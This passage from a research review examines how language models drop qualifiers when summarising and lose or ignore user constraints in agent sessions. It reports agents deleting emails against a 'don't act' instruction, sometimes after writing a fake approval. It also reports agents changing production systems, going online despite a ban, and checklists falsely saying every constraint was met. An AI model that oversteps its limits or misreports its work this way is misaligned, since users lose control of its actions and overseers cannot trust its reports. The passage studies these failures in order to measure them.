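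In these studies, clinicians seem to omit somewhat less than the models, though their own notes are far from complete. Most of the evidence comes from older models or from overall ratings, which don't show whether a summary left out an allergy or a warning.

### Guidelines, letters and leaflets

Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026), in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, tested newer models on a guideline for rehabilitation after knee-cartilage injuries. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 and a panel of three experts each summarised two parts of it in at most 300 words. The instructions asked them to say which exercises were contraindicated. Three physiotherapists rated the summaries without knowing who had written them, and their ratings showed no statistically significant differences. The study used only two source texts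 and one output per prompt, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The ratings also covered broad qualities such as accuracy and safety, so a summary could score well while omitting a contraindication.

The second half of the experiment comes closer to testing whether constraints survive. The models and the experts answered questions using only their own summaries. One question was whether patients could start deep squats immediately after surgery if they had no pain. But its wording hints at the answer, and the researchers didn't ask it again with the relevant rule removed, so a correct answer may not depend on the summary.

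Research on letters and plain-language texts often measures quality or understanding rather than omissions. *For the record*, a review of documentation software in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that AI-written letters scored higher for quality than manually written ones, and that plain-language summaries of eye conditions improved patients' understanding. Neither result would reveal a missing contraindication, and a patient who understands a leaflet may not know that it leaves out a warning.

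Drug labels would suit a stricter test. US prescribing information lists contraindications in their own section, so the tester has a ready-made list to check, part by part, against the summary.

### Lost limits on research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee examined a related loss in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in Royal Society Open Science in 2025. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

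- A statement about a specific or quantified group becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one example, a trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original text gave the weekly doses and the 26-week period, and reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

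A summary that drops a qualifier, like one that drops a constraint, can still be fluent and on topic. The statement then covers more cases, as a permission does when one of its conditions is deleted. But the original abstract doesn't forbid anything. A doctor who prescribes dulaglutide for two years goes beyond what the trial showed without breaking a rule, so a tester can't measure a compliance rate. The tester has to find a decision that depends on the qualifier. For example, a doctor choosing a drug for a teenager who also needs to lose weight might choose differently after reading the original instead of the summary.

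A summariser can be justified in broadening a finding if other trials support the wider claim, but only someone with authority over a rule can loosen it, whatever the evidence.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already had a broad conclusion by these criteria. The table shows how many of the summaries had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
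| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across all the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they didn't test this. The instructions that reduced omissions in the GPT-4 notes named the details to keep, such as allergies and quantities, which a general request for accuracy doesn't do.

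For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the articles. Press officers and journalists have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse than the specialists.

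However, the figures measure how often summaries broaden claims, not how often they drop qualifiers. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as broadening even if the sentence keeps every condition. But a summary could drop the 26-week limit and not be counted if it kept the past tense and described only the trial's participants.

### Are newer models better?

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested more recent systems on a harder task, writing a report from many sources. For each main claim in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for evidence that limited or contradicted the claim. A judge then scored from 1 to 5 how far the claim went beyond the evidence. A score of 3 or more meant that the claim was materially too strong or too broad.

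Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of the claims by GPT Sol 5.6 reached that level, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Most were moderate cases. Scores of 4 or 5 went to at most 3% of Sol's claims and 9% of Opus's, but to 23–35% of Gemini's. The problem hasn't disappeared, but these rates can't show whether it has improved or worsened since the earlier study, which used single texts and different criteria. A model's record on one kind of summary is also a poor guide to its record on another. Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study, but here both Claude systems did worse than both GPT systems.

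Some qualifiers may be lost before the model starts writing. GPT Luna 5.6, another of the systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A qualifier that appeared only in the full text of an unopened page could not have reached the report.

Models may also prefer unqualified claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated general statements of scientific results more highly than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting results, while the human respondents clearly did not. This preference could be one cause of overgeneralised summaries, but the study did not test whether a model's ratings affect what it writes.

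A model can also state a limit and then ignore it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes how GPT-5 had to say whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy. The model acknowledged that there were no randomised trials, yet answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no evidence". This looks like the scientific counterpart of operational irrelevance.

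## What is lost when an agent's history is compacted?

Compaction often removes rules that the user has set, and agents then break some of them. How many rules survive depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the material. In tests from 2026, summaries kept anywhere from none of the rules to 98% of them. Summaries omit rules much more often than they contradict them. When Salle and colleagues checked 269 constraints from real coding sessions against the next summary, 48 were missing and 3 were contradicted.

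### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox test on Summer Yue's account. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the history once it passed 100,000. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. The summary had omitted this instruction not to act in most of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails after compaction.

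| Summary | Agent deleted emails | Agent deleted nothing | Share with deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 2 | 23 | 8% |
| Lost the rule | 28 | 47 | 37% |

The gap between 8% and 37% is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would provide. Each summary was used in five sessions, so the table compares 5 summaries that kept the rule with 15 that lost it. A few unusual summaries could account for much of the difference. Restating the rule, which made deletions less common, is a better test because it leaves the summaries unchanged.

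In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails despite this reminder, it broke a rule it had just received. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails.

A summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails. Besides omitting the user's rule, the summary implied a permission the user had withheld. A judge that checks only whether the rule is present would record this as an ordinary omission.

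### How many rules survive in CONPACT?

Wang and colleagues built a broader test, CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version), which inserts rules into long histories and checks whether they remain in the compacted text. Across all methods and materials, an average of 17% of the rules survived. The table gives retention rates for five of the eight methods when the rule was in the user's first message.

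| Method | Agent histories | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% is the plain average of 24 results from very different systems, so a particular system shouldn't be expected to keep 17% of its rules. GPT-5.4-mini's six results average 50%, and the other eighteen average 6%. Six of those eighteen come from two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words that a small model scores as unimportant.

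The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences" for any that the user has mentioned. With GPT-5.4-mini, this prompt raised retention from 26% to 98% in research sessions but lowered it from 28% to 7% in chats. Each of GPT-5.4-mini's chats contained hundreds of user messages on many subjects, so the model may have filled the section with other requests, but the researchers didn't test this.

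Compaction loses more rules when the history is longer. The best methods kept about 90% of the rules when agent histories were 10,000 tokens long. The decline at longer lengths is probably due largely to the summaries hardly growing with the history, so that more has to be left out. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for 10,000-token histories and 631 tokens for 100,000-token histories, which raised the compression ratio from about 19:1 to about 160:1.

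Halving the agent histories from 100,000 tokens to 50,000 raised retention from 36% to 59% for rules in the first message, but only from 80% to 81% for rules in the last. If crowding were the only cause of loss, the late rules should have benefited too. Wang and colleagues suggest that retention depends on the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. A shorter history reduces that distance for early rules and leaves it almost unchanged for late ones.

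Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive by wording it differently. Marking the rule as important and saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised gpt-oss-120b's retention in the agent histories from 9% to 24% with Anthropic's prompt, and from 24% to 37% with the Pi prompt. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions, and repetitions beyond about thirty added hardly anything.

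Most methods preserved natural constraints somewhat better, but none kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules from GitHub issues. The user had stated these rules at the start, but keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5% of them because some agents had repeated the rule near the end of their work.

### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

Chen measured the consequences with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Overall, violations rose from 0% to 30% after compaction, but the rate varied widely among the seven models. It was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

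Agents broke the rule only when it was missing from the compacted history. In five of the models, a judge found the rule in 90 compacted histories, and the agent broke it in none of those runs. The judge found the rule missing from 315, and the agent broke it in 38% of those runs. These totals include runs in which Chen had added text to the history to make the summary lose the rule. A smaller check on 81 compaction runs, scored by a majority of three judges, gave similar results, with violations in none of the 18 runs where the rule survived and 40% of the 63 where it was dropped. One of the three judges labelled every rule as dropped, so a rule counted as surviving only if both of the others found it.

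An agent that loses a rule seems to behave roughly as if nobody had stated it. Across all seven models, a keyword search found that agents took the forbidden action in 43% of the runs where the rule had been lost, compared with 47% when no rule was stated. Chen argues that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, because DeepSeek's violation rate was 59% after compaction and 37% without a rule. But each rate comes from 27 runs, so the difference is 16 violations versus 10, which could be chance.

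The runs that kept the rule may have differed from the others in some other way, but GLM-5.1's violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the summary. Another comparison also suggests that losing the rule caused the violations. In tests of three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software didn't compact.

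Chen paired each of three summarising models with each of the same three models as actors, which gives a rough idea of which role matters more. Averaged over the acting models, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summarisers, it ranged from 29% when Claude acted to 55% when DeepSeek did. The choice of summariser therefore made about twice as much difference as the choice of acting model, at least among these three.

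Compaction raised violations of local company policies by an average of 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms. The increase was largest for a rule that emails must be in English (67 points) and one against emailing anyone outside the company (62 points). It was zero for rules against disclosing a customer's Social Security number and turning off security logging. Models often follow safety norms without a written rule, so the smaller increase doesn't show that summaries preserve those norms better.

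The comparison in *The Missing Boundary* supports the same conclusion. Agents violated the constraints in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when the summary kept them or the agent had the full history. In one task, the operator asked the agent to prepare a plan for reversing a failed software release, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The agent asked the owner for a decision when the summary included these constraints, but changed the production system when the summary omitted them.

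The experimenters left the rule out deliberately, so the 87% measures the effect of losing a rule, not how often rules are lost. It is also a high estimate, because it comes from the four tasks with the highest violation rates out of ten. The average over all ten was 62%. The summaries also changed the goal. "Prepare a rollback plan" became "recover the production API", much as the request for suggestions became a deletion task in the inbox experiment. A summary that lost the prohibition but still described the job as preparing a plan might lead to fewer violations. But there were no violations when the constraints followed the same broad goal, so stating them was enough to prevent the harm.

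### Repeated compaction

A long session can involve dozens of compactions, but most of the results so far concern only one. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* tested repeated compaction by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 coding-agent instruction files from public software projects by half in each round. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds only 10% remained.

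If every round kept 53% of the remaining rules, the share left after five would be

0.53^5 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

If every round kept 53% of the rules, as the first did, about 4% would remain after five rounds. The measured figure is 10%, so the four later rounds kept an average of (0.10 / 0.53)^(1/4) ≈ 66% each. We would expect this if some rules are easier to keep than others, perhaps because they are short or prominent. A tester who measures only the first round therefore can't predict the fifth by assuming that every round keeps the same share.

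The prompt told Sonnet to keep every safety rule word for word, which makes the 53% surprisingly low. In a larger set of 50 files, keeping only the first half preserved 50% of the rules, and keeping only the last half preserved 58%. The scoring may be partly responsible. The researchers cut off any output that exceeded its length limit, so a rule near the end could count as lost even though the model had kept it. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the loss. Single-round survival is 45–53% in the results for the four leading language models tested, but 19–42% in the limitations section.

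Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through their program-rebuilding task: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Nobody restated the rules, and a summary written from an earlier summary can't restore what the earlier one left out. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes the same point about memory in general, and predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions if the system discards the original text.

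But part of this rise probably comes from a change in which models are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Opus also compacted much less often, averaging about 5 compactions per run across the benchmarks at the lowest threshold, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for Codex. Few Opus runs would have reached a tenth summary, so the later averages come mostly from the two models that were already losing more rules.

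Information can also be lost all at once. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten operational facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the testers then deleted. The first summary contained none of them, and every later summary contained either all ten or none. This may be because the facts had appeared together as a block. A list of rules in a user's opening message could be lost in the same way.

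### Why task scores hide the loss

Researchers usually test a compaction method by checking whether the agent still finishes its work. Salle and colleagues did this while varying when compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The lower setting produced many more compactions, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Only GPT-5.3-Codex scored clearly lower, mainly on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research. Its score there fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

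Agents on these benchmarks save their work in files, so if a summary omits the details of a function, the agent can reread the file. The rule against using the internet exists only in the conversation, so the agent loses it if the summary omits it. The score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts how many tests the rebuilt program passes, and an agent that downloads the original source code can pass them all.

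To make the scores reflect such cheating, the researchers rescored the runs on two benchmarks and gave zero to any run that had broken a rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average regardless of the number of compactions. The stricter scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. But runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to break a rule for reasons unrelated to compaction.

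Timing helps to separate these explanations. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction, so lost rules can't have caused those violations. Only 1 of the GPT models' 21 rule-breaking runs broke a rule before the first compaction. But their summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time, so violations would tend to follow dropped rules even if the two were unrelated.

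A fairer comparison is between summaries that dropped a rule and summaries that kept it. In runs that hadn't broken a rule before their first compaction, agents used the internet after 23 of the 1,309 summaries that dropped the ban (1.8%) and 3 of the 351 that kept it (0.9%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). As expected, both rates were higher when the rule had been dropped, but chance could explain either difference, and the researchers don't claim that dropping the rules caused the violations.

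This is consistent with Chen's much larger effect, because Chen's agents always received a request that invited a violation, while an agent working on a programming task may have no reason to go online between two compactions.

Knowledge from training can also hide what compaction loses. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* tested 200 medical scenarios in which an agent had to use official drug warnings to decide whether to proceed with a treatment. Sonnet's compressed version preserved the relevant safety information in 81% of the scenarios, but the agent decided correctly in 92.5%, compared with 96.5% when it had the full text. The model probably already knew many of the warnings.

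Task scores can fall too. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 147 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, with context limits of 16,000 tokens or less. The agent could look up any lost information again, but its pass rate still fell as the limit shrank, especially on longer tasks. It also became less consistent, solving some tasks in one run and failing them in the next. Immediately after a compaction, it attempted more actions that the apps rejected. The reassuring scores in Salle and colleagues' study may therefore apply only to agents with much larger context limits.

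### Why do the retention figures differ so much?

Wang and colleagues found that 17% of rules survived, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% did. Both findings can be right, because the result depends on how the test is designed. Each row of this table shows how much the result changes when mainly one feature of the test is changed.

| What changed | Comparison | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilding programs | 9% and 83% |
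| Prompt | Anthropic's and Pi, GPT-5.4-mini on research sessions | 26% and 98% |
| Length of history | 100,000 and 50,000 tokens, rule in the first message | 36% and 59% |
| Length of summary | A tenth and a half of the original, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% and 53% |
| Type of instruction | How to work and what to build, real coding sessions | 64% and 94% |
| Scoring | Human labels and keyword matching, keeping the start of a file | 41% and 64% |

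The model and prompt make the largest differences, so a retention figure reported without both is of very little use. The gap in the scoring row comes largely from weakened rules. Human labellers judged that 28% of the results keyword matching had marked as preserved were weakened.

The two main studies differ in nearly all these ways. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open models and placed one unrelated rule at the start of a very long history. All their rules concerned the assistant's behaviour, such as searching the web before answering. The other study's 269 constraints came from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and more than a third of these constraints described a feature to build. Its judge also accepted constraints that the summary only implied. Counting only instructions about how to work would lower the 81% to 64%, which closes only part of the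 gap.

For someone choosing a system, the real sessions are probably the better guide to ordinary coding work with a strong model. Even in those sessions, a single compaction removed about one instruction in five.

### Are summaries written to continue the task?

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to do so correctly. *The Missing Boundary* gives a similar account. Progress is easy to describe in positive terms, such as what the agent has finished and what it will do next, and a summary can seem complete even when it omits a prohibition.

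The prompts offer some support. The stated purpose of the summary in Anthropic's default prompt is "to provide continuity", and GPT-5.4-mini kept far more rules in research sessions with an explicit instruction in the Pi prompt to include constraints. The pattern in real coding sessions also fits, since summaries dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of the feature requests. A second judge from another company found the same broad pattern.

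The feature requests might instead survive simply because the history mentions them more often. A requested feature comes up again whenever the agent plans it, writes the code and tests it, while "don't touch the login page" may appear only once. Wang and colleagues found that such repetition improves retention. None of these studies ran the test needed to separate the two explanations, which would keep the wording, position and number of mentions the same and change only whether the next step depends on the instruction.

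Other results suggest that continuity explains the losses only in part, if at all. Salle and colleagues' own prompt asked for constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped them. The files in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* were sets of instructions with no task to continue, yet half of the rules disappeared. In CONPACT, the language models tended to keep preferences, such as using metric units, more often than rules about how to reach an answer, such as searching the web first, although an agent can continue without either.

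*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes instead that rules disappear because a model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter. It cites a study in which coding agents solved as many problems when old tool results were replaced with placeholders, with nothing rewritten, as when the history was summarised. But an agent can lose a rule and still solve the problem, so this measure can miss the loss. Salle and colleagues also point out that both methods in that study left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost the rules in that prompt. In CONPACT, the two methods that shortened the history without rewriting it kept almost none of the rules.

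## Do constraints hold when a model is asked to improve its work?

When a user repeatedly asks a model to improve a plan or program, most of the original constraints hold, but the result often breaks some of them. This can happen while the constraints are still in the model's context, whereas compaction can remove them. The size of the effect varies widely between models and depends on who counts the violations.

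### Six turns with a research brief

Kruthof's DriftBench gives a model a research brief with an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. The 38 briefs come from 24 fields and contain 234 hard constraints. Kruthof chose research proposals because, unlike programs, they have no tests that automatically catch errors, so a study plan that exceeds its budget still looks complete.

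Seven models worked on each brief, usually twice in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,116 runs:

- **Single-shot:** the model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** the conversation lasts six turns, and the user says "Continue."
- **Pressure:** the conversation lasts six turns, and the user asks for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component".
- **Checkpointed:** the user applies the same pressure, but two extra turns ask the model to go back over the brief.

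In every condition, the system prompt tells the model to keep track of the constraints and prefer simple designs.

After each of the first five turns in the longer conversations, Kruthof runs a restatement probe, which copies the conversation and asks the model to repeat the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. The answer never enters the real conversation, so it can't act as a reminder. The probe tests whether the model can find and reproduce the rules at the point where its proposal departs from them. It doesn't test memory, because the brief is still in the context. The models could nearly always restate the rules, and every final probe answer that a length limit hadn't cut short scored above the 80% pass mark.

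The knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model passes the final probe but its proposal gets less than full marks for adherence. Almost every run passes the probe, so in practice this is the share of proposals that don't fully meet at least one constraint.

The rate also includes constraints that the model broke in its first draft, so it doesn't measure the effect of pressure. When a judge scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after every turn, 42.1% of its proposals were already imperfect after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. In a small pilot with coding tasks, the same model had a rate of 80% under pressure, but pressure can't explain that result because the model also broke constraints in 19 of 20 single-shot runs.

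### Two judges and four human raters

Kruthof had both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the single-shot and pressure runs. The second column of this table gives the change in the average adherence score, which ranges from 0 to 4.

| Model | Change under pressure (Opus) | Knows-but-violates (Opus) | Knows-but-violates (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.05 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
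| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.17 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.64 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.37 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.70 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Average adherence fell under pressure by almost the same amount with either judge, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. Scores were also about 0.33 lower under pressure than in the neutral condition, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the fall. These averages cover seven models, but the scores of the two GPT models hardly changed.

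As a judge, GPT-5.4 scored the same runs about half a point lower than the other judge. This had a large effect on the knows-but-violates rate because 84.5% of the pressure scores were either 3 or 4, and the threshold lies between them. Among the models tested, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate with either judge, but Llama had the highest rate with one judge and Sonnet with the other.

Most of the failures were also mild. Opus gave 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases a score of 3, which means the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly violating any. When Opus checked the constraints one by one, Llama failed 15.2% of them under pressure, and the other models failed between 2.6% and 7.6%. Llama's rate of 93.4% therefore means that nearly every proposal had some fault, even though Llama satisfied most of the constraints.

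Human raters were stricter than the judge. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, labelled the constraints in 110 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Of the 486 constraints that the judge had also labelled, the raters marked 61 as stretched or violated, including 27 outright violations. The judge marked 26, all as stretched.

Some of that gap may arise because the judge saw the model's closing checklist and the raters didn't. In the checklist, the model usually claimed that its proposal met every constraint. The commercial models' pressure and checkpointed runs had 282 stretched or violated constraints, and the checklists flagged none of them as broken. They mentioned 229 and marked 223 of those as met.

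Human raters found an outright violation in 2 of 26 single-shot proposals, compared with 15 of 41 under pressure. This supports the judges' finding that results are worse in longer, pressured conversations. The neutral condition had violations in 3 of 14 proposals, too small a sample to separate the effect of pressure from that of extra turns. The raters also disagreed. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater found 31 violations and another found 86.

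### Had the constraints become irrelevant?

In DriftBench, models recite a rule correctly while their proposals depart from it, which comes close to showing operational irrelevance. But DriftBench has no runs without the constraints, so it can't show that they had no effect. The models satisfied most constraints even under pressure, so the brief may still have influenced them strongly, though some constraints may have been redundant.

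To run the missing test, a tester would only need to delete the minimum of 10,000 residents from the measles brief, repeat the same six turns, and check whether Flash-Lite included counties with as few as 1,000 residents just as often.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the models could reproduce the rules on demand. Going back over the brief reduced the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama, and not at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kruthof leaves the cause open. A model might give the latest request more weight than the brief, favour answers that please the user, or favour proposals that look impressive.

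A model could also reasonably take "Add one more component" as permission to exceed a limit the user set earlier. A human assistant might do the same, but would probably mention that the addition breaks the limit. The models openly renegotiated a constraint in only 2 of the 282 cases.

Across all conditions, the commercial models stretched or violated 19.8% of resource limits but only 2.5% of prohibitions. This may be because constraints fail mainly when they conflict with the request, and extra components cost money but seldom require a banned method. The evidence is weak, though, because only 7 of the 234 constraints were resource limits and a model assigned the types.

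### Do prohibitions fade in long conversations?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports the opposite pattern, in which prohibitions fail while requirements hold. In its 4,416 trials, twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. Early on, the agent read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. The user then kept telling it to continue and, at a turn between 5 and 25, asked for an incident report. A program checked the report against each rule.

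Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. The paper's main result presents these figures as compliance with prohibitions in general, although they cover only that ban and that model, and contrasts them with compliance with requirements, which stayed at 100%. The table gives the model's compliance with the other prohibitions and one of the requirements, based on 30 trials at each turn.

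| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Average of the five prohibitions | 95% | 80% | 71% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average still falls, but by much less. Rule-by-rule results exist for only three other models. Qwen 3.5 went from 60% compliance with the bullet-point ban to 10% by turn 25, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half its reports at every depth. Nemotron showed no steady trend, and Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in this version of the test.

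The paper's explanation is that accumulating text draws the model's attention away from the policy. Mistral's results support this only in part. In another version of the test, adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5. The extra text made no difference at turns 10, 13 and 25, and compliance was slightly higher with it at turn 16.

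The model may instead be copying its own earlier replies. Once it has used bullet points, its history contains examples of them, just as each incident number it writes is an example of following the rule to include one. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the two explanations. The rules also differ in how easy they are to follow. Lists suit a detailed incident report, but the word "however" is rarely needed in one, so the model might have avoided that word without being told to.

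A preregistered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't find the same asymmetry. At a depth of ten, the model complied with prohibitions 39% of the time and with requirements 0% of the time. The replication did support the idea that models break rules knowingly. It also found that some of the filler conversation repeated words from the constraints and so acted as a reminder, which is a problem for this kind of test. The replication and Kruthof's low figure for prohibitions make it doubtful that prohibitions are generally more fragile than requirements. Whether a rule goes against what the model would otherwise write seems to predict fragility better.

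This kind of decay differs from deletion by compaction, even if the forbidden action is the same. A tester can see when compaction has deleted a rule, because the rule is missing from the summary. With decay, the rule is still in the context, so a retention check would pass and only the model's output or actions reveal the failure. Both can occur in one long session, and a tester who blames every late violation on compaction would miss any decay that began earlier.

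### Problems with a checkable answer

When constraints are mathematical, a program can check whether an answer satisfies them, so no human or model has to judge whether a proposal stretches a rule. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning problems, such as scheduling shifts and choosing where to open warehouses. An answer counted as feasible if it satisfied every constraint, and as optimal if it was also within 0.1% of the best possible result, which a solver had calculated.

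The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems and optimal answers to 30.5%. The models' feasible answers averaged 89–96% of the best possible result. Satisfying all the constraints was therefore the main difficulty, although Tso and colleagues point out that getting within 10% of the optimum is often easy once an answer is feasible. Feasibility varied greatly by problem type, averaging 85.0% for warehouse location and 0.8% for assigning crews. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

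The models saw each problem once, with all the rules, and nobody asked them to revise their answers, so their failures show that they had difficulty satisfying the constraints rather than that they lost them over time. The same difficulty could affect a test of repeated improvement. A proposal with more components has more ways to exceed its budget, so a model might exceed it in round six because the problem has become harder. Such a test needs a score for the first draft, and ideally one for a model that receives all the requests at once.

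*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tests whether models satisfy constraints that accumulate over several turns. Its benchmark, DRIFT-Bench, has almost the same name as Kruthof's, but its 816 test problems are logic puzzles, schedules and seating plans. Each turn adds one to three constraints, and the model's answer must satisfy every constraint given so far. For example, if the user has said that Bob is not on Tuesday, no later schedule should put him there.

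The system keeps a ledger, a running list of the constraints it has extracted from the conversation. After each turn, a solver checks whether the constraints in the ledger can all be true together and whether the answer satisfies them. Kawada uses "contradiction" for constraints that conflict with each other and "satisfiable drift" for an answer that fails to satisfy them. In tests of four open models, drift accounted for 98–100% of the errors that remained after the models had a chance to correct their answers.

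That figure is less surprising given that the benchmark accepts a new constraint only if it is compatible with all the earlier ones. A ledger that records the constraints correctly therefore can't contradict itself, so nearly every error has to appear in the answer. Still, a system that checks only whether its stored rules are consistent would miss almost all of these errors.

Accuracy also fell steeply as the conversations went on. With the correction step, gpt-oss-120b answered 93% of problems correctly at turn 1 and 40% at turn 10. Kawada describes this as models forgetting their commitments, but much of the fall would happen anyway because later answers have more constraints to satisfy. If the model had a 93% chance of satisfying each turn's new constraints, and these chances were independent, its accuracy at turn 10 would be

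0.93^10 ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

The measured 40% corresponds to about 91% per turn, so by this rough calculation the model became only slightly worse at satisfying each group of constraints. But across the three kinds of problem, more than half of its answers at turn 10 violated at least one constraint.

Showing the models their ledgers had little effect on accuracy, which fell by about 3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2 for gpt-oss-120b, and rose by about 2 for gpt-oss-20b. As in DriftBench, having the rules available wasn't enough to make the models follow them.

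### Code that loses its security checks

Security checks in a program are constraints written as code. For example, a line that rejects input longer than the available memory limits what the rest of the program may do. The check also takes time to run and makes the program longer, so a model can meet a request for faster or simpler code by removing it.

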